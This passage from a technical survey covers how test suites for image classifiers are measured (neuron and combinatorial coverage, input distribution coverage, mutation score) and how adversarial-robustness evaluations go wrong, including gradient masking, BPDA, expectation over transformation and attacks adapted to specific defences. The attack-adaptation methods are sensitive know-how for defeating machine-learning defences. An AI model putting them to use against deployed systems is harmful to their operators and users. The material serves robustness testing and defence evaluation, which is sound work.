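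CLEVER estimates can be badly wrong when a network's gradients are misleading, as Goodfellow's staircase example showed. Every network for a given dataset received the same test images, so the first result concerns differences between networks. It does not show whether raising coverage on one network reveals more of its weaknesses. The study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues addresses that question more directly, but for ordinary errors rather than attacks. The image classifiers in both studies were convolutional networks, most of them small or old by now, so the figures may not apply to vision transformers.

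### Coverage, diversity and the power to reveal faults

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use coverage, diversity or the power to reveal faults as evidence for another of the three, although a test suite can have any one without the other two. Coverage is how much of a list of requirements the suite fulfils, diversity is how much its images differ from one another, and the power to reveal faults is how many separate faults it exposes.

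Two photographs of the same handwritten 7 could give LeNet-1 full neuron coverage, even if they look almost identical and the network classifies both correctly. Forty photographs of 40 kinds of road sign are diverse, but a classifier may label all of them correctly. If k is 1,000, they also cover at most 4% of the sections, because each image reaches at most one section per neuron. Five hundred adversarial copies of one stop-sign photograph may all cause errors, but they show the same sign and may leave most neurons in the same states as the original, and the errors might count as a single fault.

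What counts as diverse depends on how one measures it. By pixel values, an adversarial example is almost a duplicate of the original photograph, but by the outputs of the network's neurons it can be far away. Kim and colleagues use this to challenge the experiment with noisy copies, in which Yuan and colleagues took for granted that 10,000 photographs are more diverse than copies of 100. They compared the distribution of neuron outputs for such copies with that for the full CIFAR-10 test set, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical:

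| Source of the noisy copies | Distance from the full test set |
|---|---|
| 100 random photographs | 0.00006 |
| 100 photographs chosen to be typical of 100 clusters | 0.00008 |
| 100 photographs from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

Noisy copies of 100 random photographs closely reproduce the neuron outputs of the full set, but noisy copies of photographs from one cluster do not. Noisy copies can therefore be about as diverse as the full set by at least one measure. This does not make them as good as new photographs, because they still show only the same 100 signs.

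Kim and colleagues also tested the assumption that images with harmless adversarial changes make a weak test suite. On 101 copies of a network with deliberately planted faults, the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set exposed 44 of the faulty copies and a suite of such images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but they were clearly not useless. Kim and colleagues explain that the changes push images closer to the boundary between two labels, where a small fault in the network can change which label it assigns.

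For future comparisons of criteria, they recommend building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests in the one before. The order from weaker to stronger is then certain, without assuming which images are more diverse, and researchers can measure how strongly each criterion responds as the suites expose more faults.

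## Coverage of the input space and mutation score

A road-sign classifier can have 95% neuron coverage even though nobody has tested it on a foggy night. Testers can instead measure completeness by listing the conditions in which the model has to work and counting how many of them appear in the test images. This count does not depend on the network, so it stays the same when the developer retrains or replaces the model.

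For automated driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) quotes a definition that includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and features of the traffic and the road.

### Counting combinations of conditions

Suppose the testers of a road-sign classifier choose four factors: weather (dry, rain or fog), light (day or night), distance (near, middle or far) and occlusion (sign fully visible or partly hidden). Distance is continuous, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first divide such factors into a finite set of values. If "far" means anything beyond 40 metres, a photograph taken at 45 metres covers that value, although the classifier may still fail at 100 metres.

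The four factors have 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 full combinations. A tester could photograph all of these, but ten factors with five values each would have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Combinatorial testing therefore requires only that every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test image:

t-way coverage = (valid combinations of t values that appear in the test images) / (all valid combinations of t values)

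With t = 2, testers count pairs of values. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) gives the rationale, which is that most failures in ordinary software come from interactions between only a few parameters. Image classifiers may behave differently. The road-sign example has 37 pairs:

| Factors | Pairs of values |
|---|---|
| Weather and light | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Weather and distance | 3 × 3 = 9 |
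| Weather and occlusion | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Light and distance | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Light and occlusion | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Distance and occlusion | 3 × 2 = 6 |

One image has one value for each factor, so it covers six pairs, or 16%. More images with the same conditions add no pairs. A second image that differs only in weather adds three, and one that differs in all four factors adds six.

Testers need at least nine images to cover every pair, because each image covers only one of the nine pairs of weather and distance. These nine are enough:

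| Image | Weather | Distance | Light | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Near | Day | Visible |
| 2 | Dry | Middle | Night | Visible |
| 3 | Dry | Far | Day | Partly hidden |
| 4 | Rain | Near | Night | Partly hidden |
| 5 | Rain | Middle | Day | Visible |
| 6 | Rain | Far | Day | Visible |
| 7 | Fog | Near | Day | Visible |
| 8 | Fog | Middle | Day | Partly hidden |
| 9 | Fog | Far | Night | Visible |

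Suppose the classifier fails only on partly hidden signs in fog at night. Image 9 shows fog at night, image 8 a partly hidden sign in fog, and image 4 a partly hidden sign at night, but no image has all three conditions. The testers would report 100% pair coverage and no errors. Three-way coverage would reveal the gap, because the nine images contain only 34 of the 60 combinations of three values, or 57%. Covering all 60 takes at least 18 images.

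### Which combinations count

Sahu and Carlan use a tool that reads each image's labels for weather, lighting and other conditions, and suggests missing combinations. Some suggestions are implausible, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so testers have to filter them. Coverage can't reach 100% if impossible combinations stay in the count, but also removing combinations that are merely hard to photograph raises coverage without any further testing.

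Sahu and Carlan tried their process on a stop-sign recogniser and a network that marks railway tracks. They added images to each test set, some to fill gaps in the conditions covered and others chosen by different measures, and the measured performance of both networks fell. They conclude that the new images exposed weaknesses. However, the process favours images that lower performance, so the fall was to be expected, and it does not show how much the coverage measure contributed.

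Coverage also weights every combination equally, so it cannot measure how often a model will fail in use. Estimating that failure rate requires sampling images according to how common each condition is.

### Coverage in a learned feature space

A list of conditions depends on the judgement of the people who write it, and somebody has to label every photograph. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can replace the list and the manual labels with features learned from the training images. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a small set of numbers, one for each feature. A second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the image from those numbers. Because the set is small, the encoder has to keep what varies most between images, such as the tilt of a handwritten digit. Training also pushes the values of each feature towards a bell curve, so they are easy to divide into equally likely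 intervals.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, show how measuring coverage of the input space can reveal gaps in a test suite. They reduced images of handwritten digits to two features and divided each feature into ten intervals, giving a grid of 100 cells. A suite of 45 images covered 34 cells. They had deliberately left the digits 2 and 6 out of the suite, and when they used a decoder to generate images from some of the empty cells, it produced 2s and 6s. Another empty cell produced a 0 in a style that the suite lacked.

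A full grid soon becomes too large, because seven features with ten intervals each already have 10 million cells. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, therefore count combinations of t features, as in the road-sign example. Input distribution coverage (IDC) takes five steps:

1. A filter rejects test images that are too unlike the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into a list of features.
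3. The tester discards features that hardly vary from image to image.
4. The tester divides each remaining feature into intervals.
5. A program counts the combinations of t intervals that the images cover, and divides by the number of feasible combinations.

Dola and colleagues demonstrate this on four small images meant to show white shapes on a black background. The filter rejects one that is entirely black. The encoder produces ten features, but only five carry information, and each of these has four intervals. With t = 1, there are 5 × 4 = 20 intervals to cover. The three remaining images cover 11 of them, so coverage is 55%. The decoder can then generate two new images that cover the other nine. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues later used the same feature space to generate rare images that are likely to cause errors (*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, 2024).

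For their main experiments, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa chose t = 3 and 20 intervals per feature. One of their autoencoders for handwritten digits had six features, which form 20 groups of three. Each group has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of intervals, so there are up to 160,000 to cover. The 10,000 images of the standard test set covered 59%.

The filter prevents testers from raising coverage with meaningless images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that existing coverage measures could not distinguish valid images from invalid ones. But the result depends on the filter. Dola and colleagues ran three filters on the same 2,000 generated images, and they accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845. The result also depends on the autoencoder. For pictures of clothing, two of their autoencoders had four useful features and another had 15. Two IDC percentages are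 therefore comparable only if testers used the same filter, autoencoder and settings.

### A condition the autoencoder never learned

Suppose none of the training photographs of road signs shows snow. The autoencoder then has no examples from which to learn a feature for snow, and the grid has no cells for it. If a tester adds a snowy photograph, the filter may reject it as too unlike the training data, and it adds nothing to coverage. If the filter accepts the photograph, the encoder can describe it only with the features it has already learned. It may place the photograph among bright or foggy scenes, in cells that other images already cover.

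In both cases, IDC can reach 100% without any snowy photographs, and the classifier is likely to be weak on snow because it learned from the same training images. A list written by people would include snow if one of them thought of it. Testers can reduce the risk by using both methods and by looking at the images that the filter rejects instead of deleting them.

### Does covering more of the input space find more errors?

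Dola and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of misclassified images, for classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. These correlations are weak evidence for IDC, because each test suite contained all the images of the one before it plus some new ones, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall. The number of images in the suite would have correlated almost as strongly with the number of errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing suites of equal size, as described in the previous section.

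An experiment with the white shapes gives better evidence that IDC measures variety rather than quantity. In one case, a suite with shapes of two sizes had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised coverage to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Before coverage levelled off, adding variety raised it more than adding quantity in 585 of 750 such comparisons. The exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

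Byun and colleagues compared ways to select up to 10,000 images from a large pool. They tested their own measure, which counts cells in the full grid, on three networks per task. The table gives the share of selected images that caused a failure:

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 photographs | Steering from a car's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the learned feature space (finer grid) | 11–12% | 40–65% |
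| Random | About 11% (two networks) | 16–17% |
| Images on which the network is least certain | 25–43% | 56–78% |

Coverage in the feature space helped greatly on the driving images, which were taken in different conditions from the training images, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Choosing the images on which the network was least certain worked better on both tasks. However, that method doesn't measure completeness, because it could select 10,000 difficult images of foggy nights and leave every other condition untested.

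### Geometric diversity and decision-boundary coverage

Geometric diversity, the volume-based measure from the study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, needs no list of requirements. If V is a table with one row of features per image, then

geometric diversity = det(V · Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so their diversity is 1. If the second image has the features (0.8, 0.6), it is more like the first, and the diversity falls to 0.36. A single duplicate reduces the diversity of a suite of any size to 0, so testers must remove duplicates first. The diversity is also 0 if a suite has more images than features. Geometric diversity can help a tester choose between two suites of the same size, but it does not show what either suite lacks.

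Decision-boundary coverage measures how well the test images cover the regions near the points where the model's label changes. Measuring it requires finding boundary points for each pair of classes, and there are 45 pairs for ten classes and 499,500 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Testing the tests with faulty copies

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite would notice a fault that somebody has planted. The tester makes many faulty copies of the model, called mutants, and runs the suite on each. A mutant counts as killed if the suite can tell it apart from the original:

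mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants

*DeepMutation* (2018) introduced two ways to make mutants of neural networks. The tester can alter a trained network directly, for example by changing some of its parameters, or introduce a fault into the training data or training program and train a new network.

Researchers disagree on what counts as killing. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, give an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original network classifies correctly. The first mutant misclassifies the first two images, and the second mutant misclassifies all four. Three published definitions give different scores:

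| What the tester counts | Mutation score |
|---|---|
| Mutants that at least one image kills | 2/2 = 100% |
| Digit classes killed, out of ten per mutant | (2 + 3)/20 = 25% |
| Share of mutants that each image kills, averaged over the images | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 75% |

The average in the last row can fall when the suite grows. A fifth image that kills neither mutant would lower it to 3/5, or 60%, even though the suite would still detect everything it did before.

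The choice of mutants matters as much as the definition. Almost any image kills a mutant whose planted fault wrecks the network, and no image can kill one whose fault changes nothing. The tool DeepMutation++ therefore discards mutants whose accuracy is below 90% of the original network's, as well as mutants killed by more than a fifth of the images.

### Why random training complicates the comparison

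Training starts from random parameters, so two networks trained on the same data with the same program will label some images differently. If one differing label were enough to kill a retrained mutant, a test suite could kill a copy that contains no fault.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) address this in *DeepCrime*, a tool that plants faults modelled on real ones before training. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), DeepCrime by default trains the original and each mutant 20 times each and compares the two groups with a statistical test. Suppose the 20 originals average 98.0% accuracy on the test suite, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is 0.2 × √(2/20), or about 0.06 points. If the networks with one planted fault average 97.0%, the gap is about 16 standard errors and the suite kills the mutant. If those with another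 fault average 97.95%, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the mutant survives.

The repeated training takes a long time. In a comparison by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues on a small classifier of handwritten digits, DeepCrime took more than 123 hours, while DeepMutation++, which alters the trained network, took less than 49 minutes. Altering the trained network also avoids the randomness of training, because the mutant and the original share all parameters except those the tester changed. Critics object that such alterations do not resemble the faults developers introduce.

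### What mutation score predicts

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues nevertheless found the mutants that take less computation useful. They tested how well four measures predict the fault detection rate, the share of a network's faults that a test set reveals. The measures' relationship to this rate was strong, but for most networks it was far from linear, and its shape varied widely between networks. A mutation score of 80% can therefore mean good fault detection for one network and poor detection for another, so no single pass mark would suit both.

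They solve this by using the training set to fit a separate prediction formula for each network. The average error was 9 percentage points for mutation score, 17 for a form of surprise coverage and 18 for IDC. This is the strongest evidence for any measure in this section, but it applies only to test images from the same distribution as the training images, which excludes an attacker's images.

A high mutation score also doesn't mean that the images are varied. Dola and colleagues divided a test set of clothing pictures in two and measured both halves:

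| Test suite | Mutation score (DeepCrime) | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes and bags only | 91.9% | 25.2% |
| Clothes only | 80.6% | 36.7% |
| Full test set | 100% | 57.0% |

A suite with no shirts or dresses killed 92% of the mutants. Part of the drop in IDC comes from the smaller number of images, but a tester who looked only at the mutation score could easily miss that most kinds of clothing were absent.

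Mutation score is also limited for vulnerability tests because, under the standard definition, only images that the original network classifies correctly can kill a mutant. A suite of 100 adversarial images that the original network misclassifies would have a mutation score of 0%, although each image proves a vulnerability.

### What each measure needs

ADEPT is a program that runs many of these measures from one command line. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) describe in *ADEPT* what each measure requires in addition to the test images:

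| Measure | What the tester supplies | What the program prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron and top-k coverage | The model | Nothing in advance |
| k-multisection and boundary coverage | The model and training data | The range of each neuron's outputs |
| Surprise measures | The model and training data | Neuron outputs for the training images |
| IDC | A trained autoencoder | The features of each test image |
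| Decision-boundary coverage | The model | Points where the label changes |
| Mutation score | The model and training data | Mutants, some of which need retraining |

A tester who can only send images to a supplier's server has neither the network's parameters nor its training data. Of this section's measures, that tester can use geometric diversity and a hand-written list of conditions. The tester can also use IDC, but only with an autoencoder trained on similar images.

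Kao and colleagues cite interviews in which industrial practitioners described the existing tools as hard to use. Each measure had its own workflow, the tools did not work well with others, and some measures had no public program. Kao and colleagues add that some published programs depend on broken software packages. ADEPT gives all the measures the same interface and stores intermediate results, such as mutants, so that users do not have to recompute them. It currently accepts only models built with Keras, one of several common libraries.

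Even with easier tools, testers must decide which measure to use and how high a score is enough. ADEPT has default settings, but a tester still has to justify them. It calculates the score by dividing by all the mutants it generated, so the score cannot reach 100% if some of them behave exactly like the original. A measure designed for a testing goal is not always the best one for it. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) found that, for one of the goals it examined, measures that encourage varied images outperformed measures designed for that goal.

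### Attacks inside a covered cell

Image 1 in the road-sign example shows a visible sign, near the camera, on a dry day. If the classifier labels it correctly, the testers mark that combination as covered. An attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The altered photograph has the same combination of conditions, so it adds nothing to coverage, but the classifier may now output a speed limit. The same can happen in a learned feature space, where a faint change may leave the image in the same cell. Coverage requires only one image from each cell, although a cell contains an enormous number of possible images.

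Byun and colleagues liken testing for ordinary errors to checking that software works, and testing for adversarial robustness to trying to break into it. They argue that testers must do each separately. Testers can still use the list of conditions to plan the attacks. They could attack photographs from all 36 combinations and report robust accuracy for each, which would show whether the classifier is easier to fool in fog than on a dry day. With 100 photographs per combination, each result would have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, so only large differences would be visible.

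## Coverage of attacks and closeness to the worst case

An attack campaign that lacks either depth or breadth can make a model look more robust than it is. Depth is how close the search comes to the smallest successful change, and breadth is the range of threat models and attack families it tries. Suppose one team tests a road-sign classifier with a single strong L∞ attack, run for 10,000 steps per image. Another team tests the same classifier with quick versions of ten attacks under four norms, some with access to the gradients and some without. The first team's campaign probably has more depth, while the second's has more breadth.

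Scionis and colleagues give figures that show the cost of too little breadth. They ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks under three norms, using 1,000 images. The table shows the robust accuracy of two networks whose developers had trained them against different attacks:

| Network | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
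| Trained against L1 attacks | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |

Testers who tried only L∞ attacks would conclude that the first network is 31 points ahead. Under L1 attacks it is 43 points behind, which they could not discover by searching longer under L∞.

Coverage also depends on how the attacks search for inputs that fool the model. Some attacks follow the gradient, some use only the class scores, and hard-label attacks use only the final label. Carlini and colleagues recommend using at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack, because a defence that stops one search method may not stop another.

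### Attacks that resemble one another

The number of attacks in a campaign is a poor measure of breadth. The basic iterative method (BIM), for example, is nearly identical to PGD, except that PGD starts from a random point. Carlini and colleagues consider running both less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, PGD breaks 40 of them, and nine variants of PGD break the same 40. Robust accuracy after all ten attacks is 60%, the same as after PGD alone. Adding a gradient-free attack that breaks only 25 images, including ten that PGD did not break, would lower it to 50%.

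Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a way to tell whether a set of attacks is representative. They ran ten attacks in 222 configurations on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10 and kept the 18,062 altered images that fooled a small classifier. They also ran two detectors, programs meant to flag adversarial images, and described each change with 12 numbers (the four norms and eight measures of image quality).

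Next, they trained a third program to predict from these 12 numbers whether a detector would flag an image. They trained it on nine of the attacks and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each attack. If the predictions are accurate, the tenth attack probably resembles some of the other nine. The table gives the accuracy for five of the attacks:

| Attack left out | Detector MagNet | Detector Squeezer |
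|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| Elastic net | 93% | 96% |
| PGD | 95% | 76% |
| Fast gradient method | 64% | 68% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40% | 32% |

By this measure, BIM adds nothing to the set, and the Carlini–Wagner attack is unlike any of the others. Knowing how the algorithms work would not have been enough to predict all of these results, since BIM is the fast gradient method repeated in small steps. The size of the change to an image does not reliably predict them either. One Carlini–Wagner image and one elastic-net image had the same L2 size, 33.87, and almost the same size under the other norms, but both detectors flagged only the Carlini–Wagner image.

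Puccetti and colleagues suggest grouping similar attacks and testing with one from each group. Their results cover two detectors and one small network, so they do not yet justify dropping attacks from a vulnerability test. The 100% for BIM is also hard to interpret without knowing how many BIM images the detectors flagged. If the detectors flagged all of them, a program that always predicted "flagged" would also score 100%. Testers can check for redundancy more directly by counting, for each attack, the images that only that attack breaks.

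### The Attack Optimality Index

To measure depth, a tester would ideally compare the changes an attack finds with the smallest ones that exist. Those are unknown, so the attack frontier, the smallest change that any attack in a pool found on each image, takes their place. AttackBench, the benchmark that Cinà and colleagues describe, scores each attack by how close it comes to the frontier. Scionis and colleagues call this score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

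AOI = (c · ε_min − area for the attack) / (c · ε_min − area for the frontier)

Here c is the model's clean accuracy, and ε_min is the smallest budget at which robust accuracy on the frontier reaches 0. Each area is measured under a robustness curve from a budget of 0 to ε_min. An attack that found no adversarial examples would leave the curve flat at c, with an area of c · ε_min. The index is therefore the share of the frontier's reduction in area that the attack achieves by itself. It ranges from 0 for such an attack to 1 for one that matches the frontier.

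Suppose the ten changes for model B, from the earlier example, are the frontier, and an attack T finds these changes on the same images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Attack T | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 20 |

The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance, which is 10.1 for the frontier and 11.0 for T. Clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches 0 at a budget of 20, so c · ε_min is 18. The index is

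(18 − 11.0) / (18 − 10.1) = 7.0 / 7.9 = 0.89

At a budget of 8, T gives a robust accuracy of 60%, while the frontier gives 50%.

The index does not determine the error at any one budget. Suppose another attack, U, finds changes of 0, 2, 3, 6, 7, 17, 18, 18, 19 and 20. Its mean is also 11.0 and its index also 0.89, but at a budget of 8 it gives the correct robust accuracy of 50%, because its errors occur only at larger budgets. A tester whose threat model sets a particular budget therefore needs to know the robust accuracy at that budget as well as the index.

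AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries, so that none scores higher just by running longer. It counts each run of an image through the network, and each calculation of the gradient, as one query. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks and averaged each attack's index over the networks. σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently came closest to the frontier. VFGA was very fast but much less effective on more complex models.

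The strong and weak implementations of APGD mentioned earlier would both satisfy the APGD entry on a checklist of attacks, so testers should name the implementation they used and its settings.

### Choosing attacks on a limited budget

Computing a frontier takes a lot of time because every attack in the pool has to run on every image. Scionis and colleagues looked for a smaller selection of attacks that comes almost as close to the worst case. Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks, which they also ran from several random starting points and towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries per image.

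The program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries to the attack where they raise the average index most per query. If 200 more queries for one attack would raise the index by 0.6 points and 100 more for another would raise it by 0.4, the program chooses the second. It stops when it has used the total budget or no addition helps. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 queries because running them longer rarely found smaller changes.

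The program made its selections using 17 robust networks, for total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues then tested the selections on 13 other networks. The average index on these was within 0.4 points of that on the original 17, so the selections were not specific to the networks used to make them. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries increased the average index from 97.8% to 98.9% under L1, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% under L∞.

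The next table compares the selections with AutoAttack on the 13 new networks. It counts the networks on which a selection did at least as well, first by the index, which covers the whole robustness curve, and then by robust accuracy at the standard budget:

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard budget, 4,000 queries | Standard budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
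| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The advantage is clearest under L2. With 12,000 queries, robust accuracy at the standard budget was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack, and on one ImageNet network it was 15.5% instead of 20.3%. Under L1, robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average. Under L∞, it was 0.2 points higher, so AutoAttack remains slightly stronger in the setting developers test most often.

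The two comparisons have opposite biases. The comparison at the standard budget favours AutoAttack because it searches at one budget at a time. The whole-curve comparison favours the selections because the frontier comes from the same pool as they do and excludes AutoAttack's results. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries on these networks, fewer than the largest selection, but it gave robust accuracy at only one budget.

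A selection with an index close to 100% can still miss adversarial examples on some images. On one ImageNet network, the 12,000-query selection had an index of 99.37% under L∞. Robust accuracy was 33.1% under this selection and 32.2% under AutoAttack, so the selection missed adversarial examples on at least nine of the 1,000 images.

### Weaknesses that the whole pool misses

If attack T had been the only attack in the pool, its own results would have been the frontier and its index would have been 1 instead of 0.89. The index measures closeness to the best result found so far, so a weakness that no attack in the pool finds does not affect it.

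A larger pool helps only if the new attacks fail for different reasons. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs contains only gradient-based white-box attacks. If a model's gradients are misleading, all of these attacks may fail on the same images, and each can have an index near 1 even if it greatly overestimates robustness. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding black-box attacks, which their method allows because it needs only a distance for each image.

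### How gradients become misleading

Gradient masking leaves an attack with no useful direction in which to change the image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes two common causes.

"Shattered" gradients occur when part of the model has no usable slope, as with the rounding step in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER. The attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Weng and colleagues used in their reply. BPDA ignores the step only when calculating the gradient, and it works when the step's output is close to its input.

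A model has "stochastic" gradients when it includes randomness, for example by randomly shifting or rotating each image before classifying it. Suppose that, under four random rotations, brightening a pixel changes the loss by +3, −2, +4 and −1. An attacker who wants to raise the loss but tries only one rotation has an even chance of changing the pixel in the wrong direction. The average over all four is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EoT).

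Gradient-free attacks such as Square often expose gradient masking, but Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models tend to defeat those attacks as well.

### Checking whether an attack has failed

Some results are impossible or very unlikely if an attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues list many such checks, including these:

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
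| Compares an attack of many steps with a single-step attack | The longer attack succeeds more often |
| Doubles the number of steps | The success rate stays about the same |
| Raises the perturbation budget | The success rate never falls and eventually reaches 100% |
| Allows an L∞ change of half the brightness range | Accuracy falls to random guessing, because any image can become plain grey |
| Tries gradient-free attacks or random noise | They break few images that the gradient-based attack missed |
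| Fixes the model's random choices | The attack succeeds |
| Removes the defence | The attack succeeds |

They caution that passing every check is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. An ineffective defence could pass them all.

Pintor and colleagues turned similar ideas into six indicators that a program can calculate while an attack runs:

| Problem | Warning sign | Usual repair |
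|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA |
| Unreliable gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EoT |
| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the model but the last one did not | Keep the best image |
| Search stopped too early | The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | More or larger steps |
| Defence left out of the attack | The image fools a substitute but not the real model | Attack the complete model |
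| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

For example, the program measures the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 from the image. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.3 on average at those points, it varies by 15%, and the program warns that the gradient is unreliable.

Pintor and colleagues found a programming mistake that discarded successful attacks. In the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, PGD returned the last image it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This happened on 23% of the images in their rerun of one published evaluation.

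They then repaired the attacks on seven defences, using 100 images each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, under two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, and under the repaired attack:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
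| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble of networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-image detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Extra class for suspicious images | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The standard attacks exposed some of these defences but not others, and neither loss was always better. Only the logits ratio worked against defensive distillation, which makes the probabilities so extreme that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, while only cross-entropy worked against the detector. The k-winners-take-all defence makes the loss vary erratically. The repaired attack on it still triggered warnings, so the defence's true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

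As controls, Pintor and colleagues attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was 0% for the first and 48% for the second, and no indicator gave a warning for either. However, they had chosen the seven defences mostly because earlier work had shown that the evaluations of those defences were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the indicators can catch known mistakes, but it doesn't measure how common such mistakes are.

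In attacks on six further models, including several from RobustBench, the "search stuck" indicator gave a warning for every model. Ten images were checked per model, and the attack failed on two to ten of them even with no limit on how much the image could be changed. This is a reason to try other attacks, but it does not show how far they would lower robust accuracy at 8/255.

The absence of warnings does not measure robustness either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradients. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first error. A smooth loss curve can suggest that the search is progressing normally, but measuring robustness still requires counting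 the errors.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or modifies for a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of an evaluation. Researchers develop and tune standard attacks on existing models, so these attacks may well work badly on a new defence. Carlini and colleagues also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each image, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model.

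The JPEG defence, which compresses each image before passing it to an ordinary network, shows what adapting an attack involves. The original evaluation attacked the network without the compression step, then submitted the resulting images to the complete model. When Pintor and colleagues reran this evaluation, compression undid many of the changes and robust accuracy was 74%. It fell to 1% when they used BPDA to attack through the compression step and made the attack aim for confident errors.

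The defence with an extra class for suspicious images required a different adaptation of the attack. PGD sometimes got stuck in that class, where the model rejects the image instead of mislabelling it. Pintor and colleagues changed the loss so that the attack avoided rejection, and ran it for longer. The diverse ensemble needed no special method. Its original evaluation used ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 0%.

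Such reversals are common. Pintor and colleagues report that researchers found incorrect evaluations of 13 defences published after the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

Adaptation is hard to include in a measure of breadth because nobody can list in advance the attacks that an unfamiliar defence will require. Pintor and colleagues note that judging whether an attack is really adaptive is mostly subjective. Their indicator detects one clear failure, which is an attack that leaves out the defence. To judge other cases, a reader needs a description of how the defence is supposed to work and what the testers did to get around it. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully adapted attacks to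 a long table of similar ones.

### Automated adaptive evaluation

Checking a defence takes expert time, so researchers can check only a limited number. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-evaluated earlier defences. In one large re-evaluation, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work.

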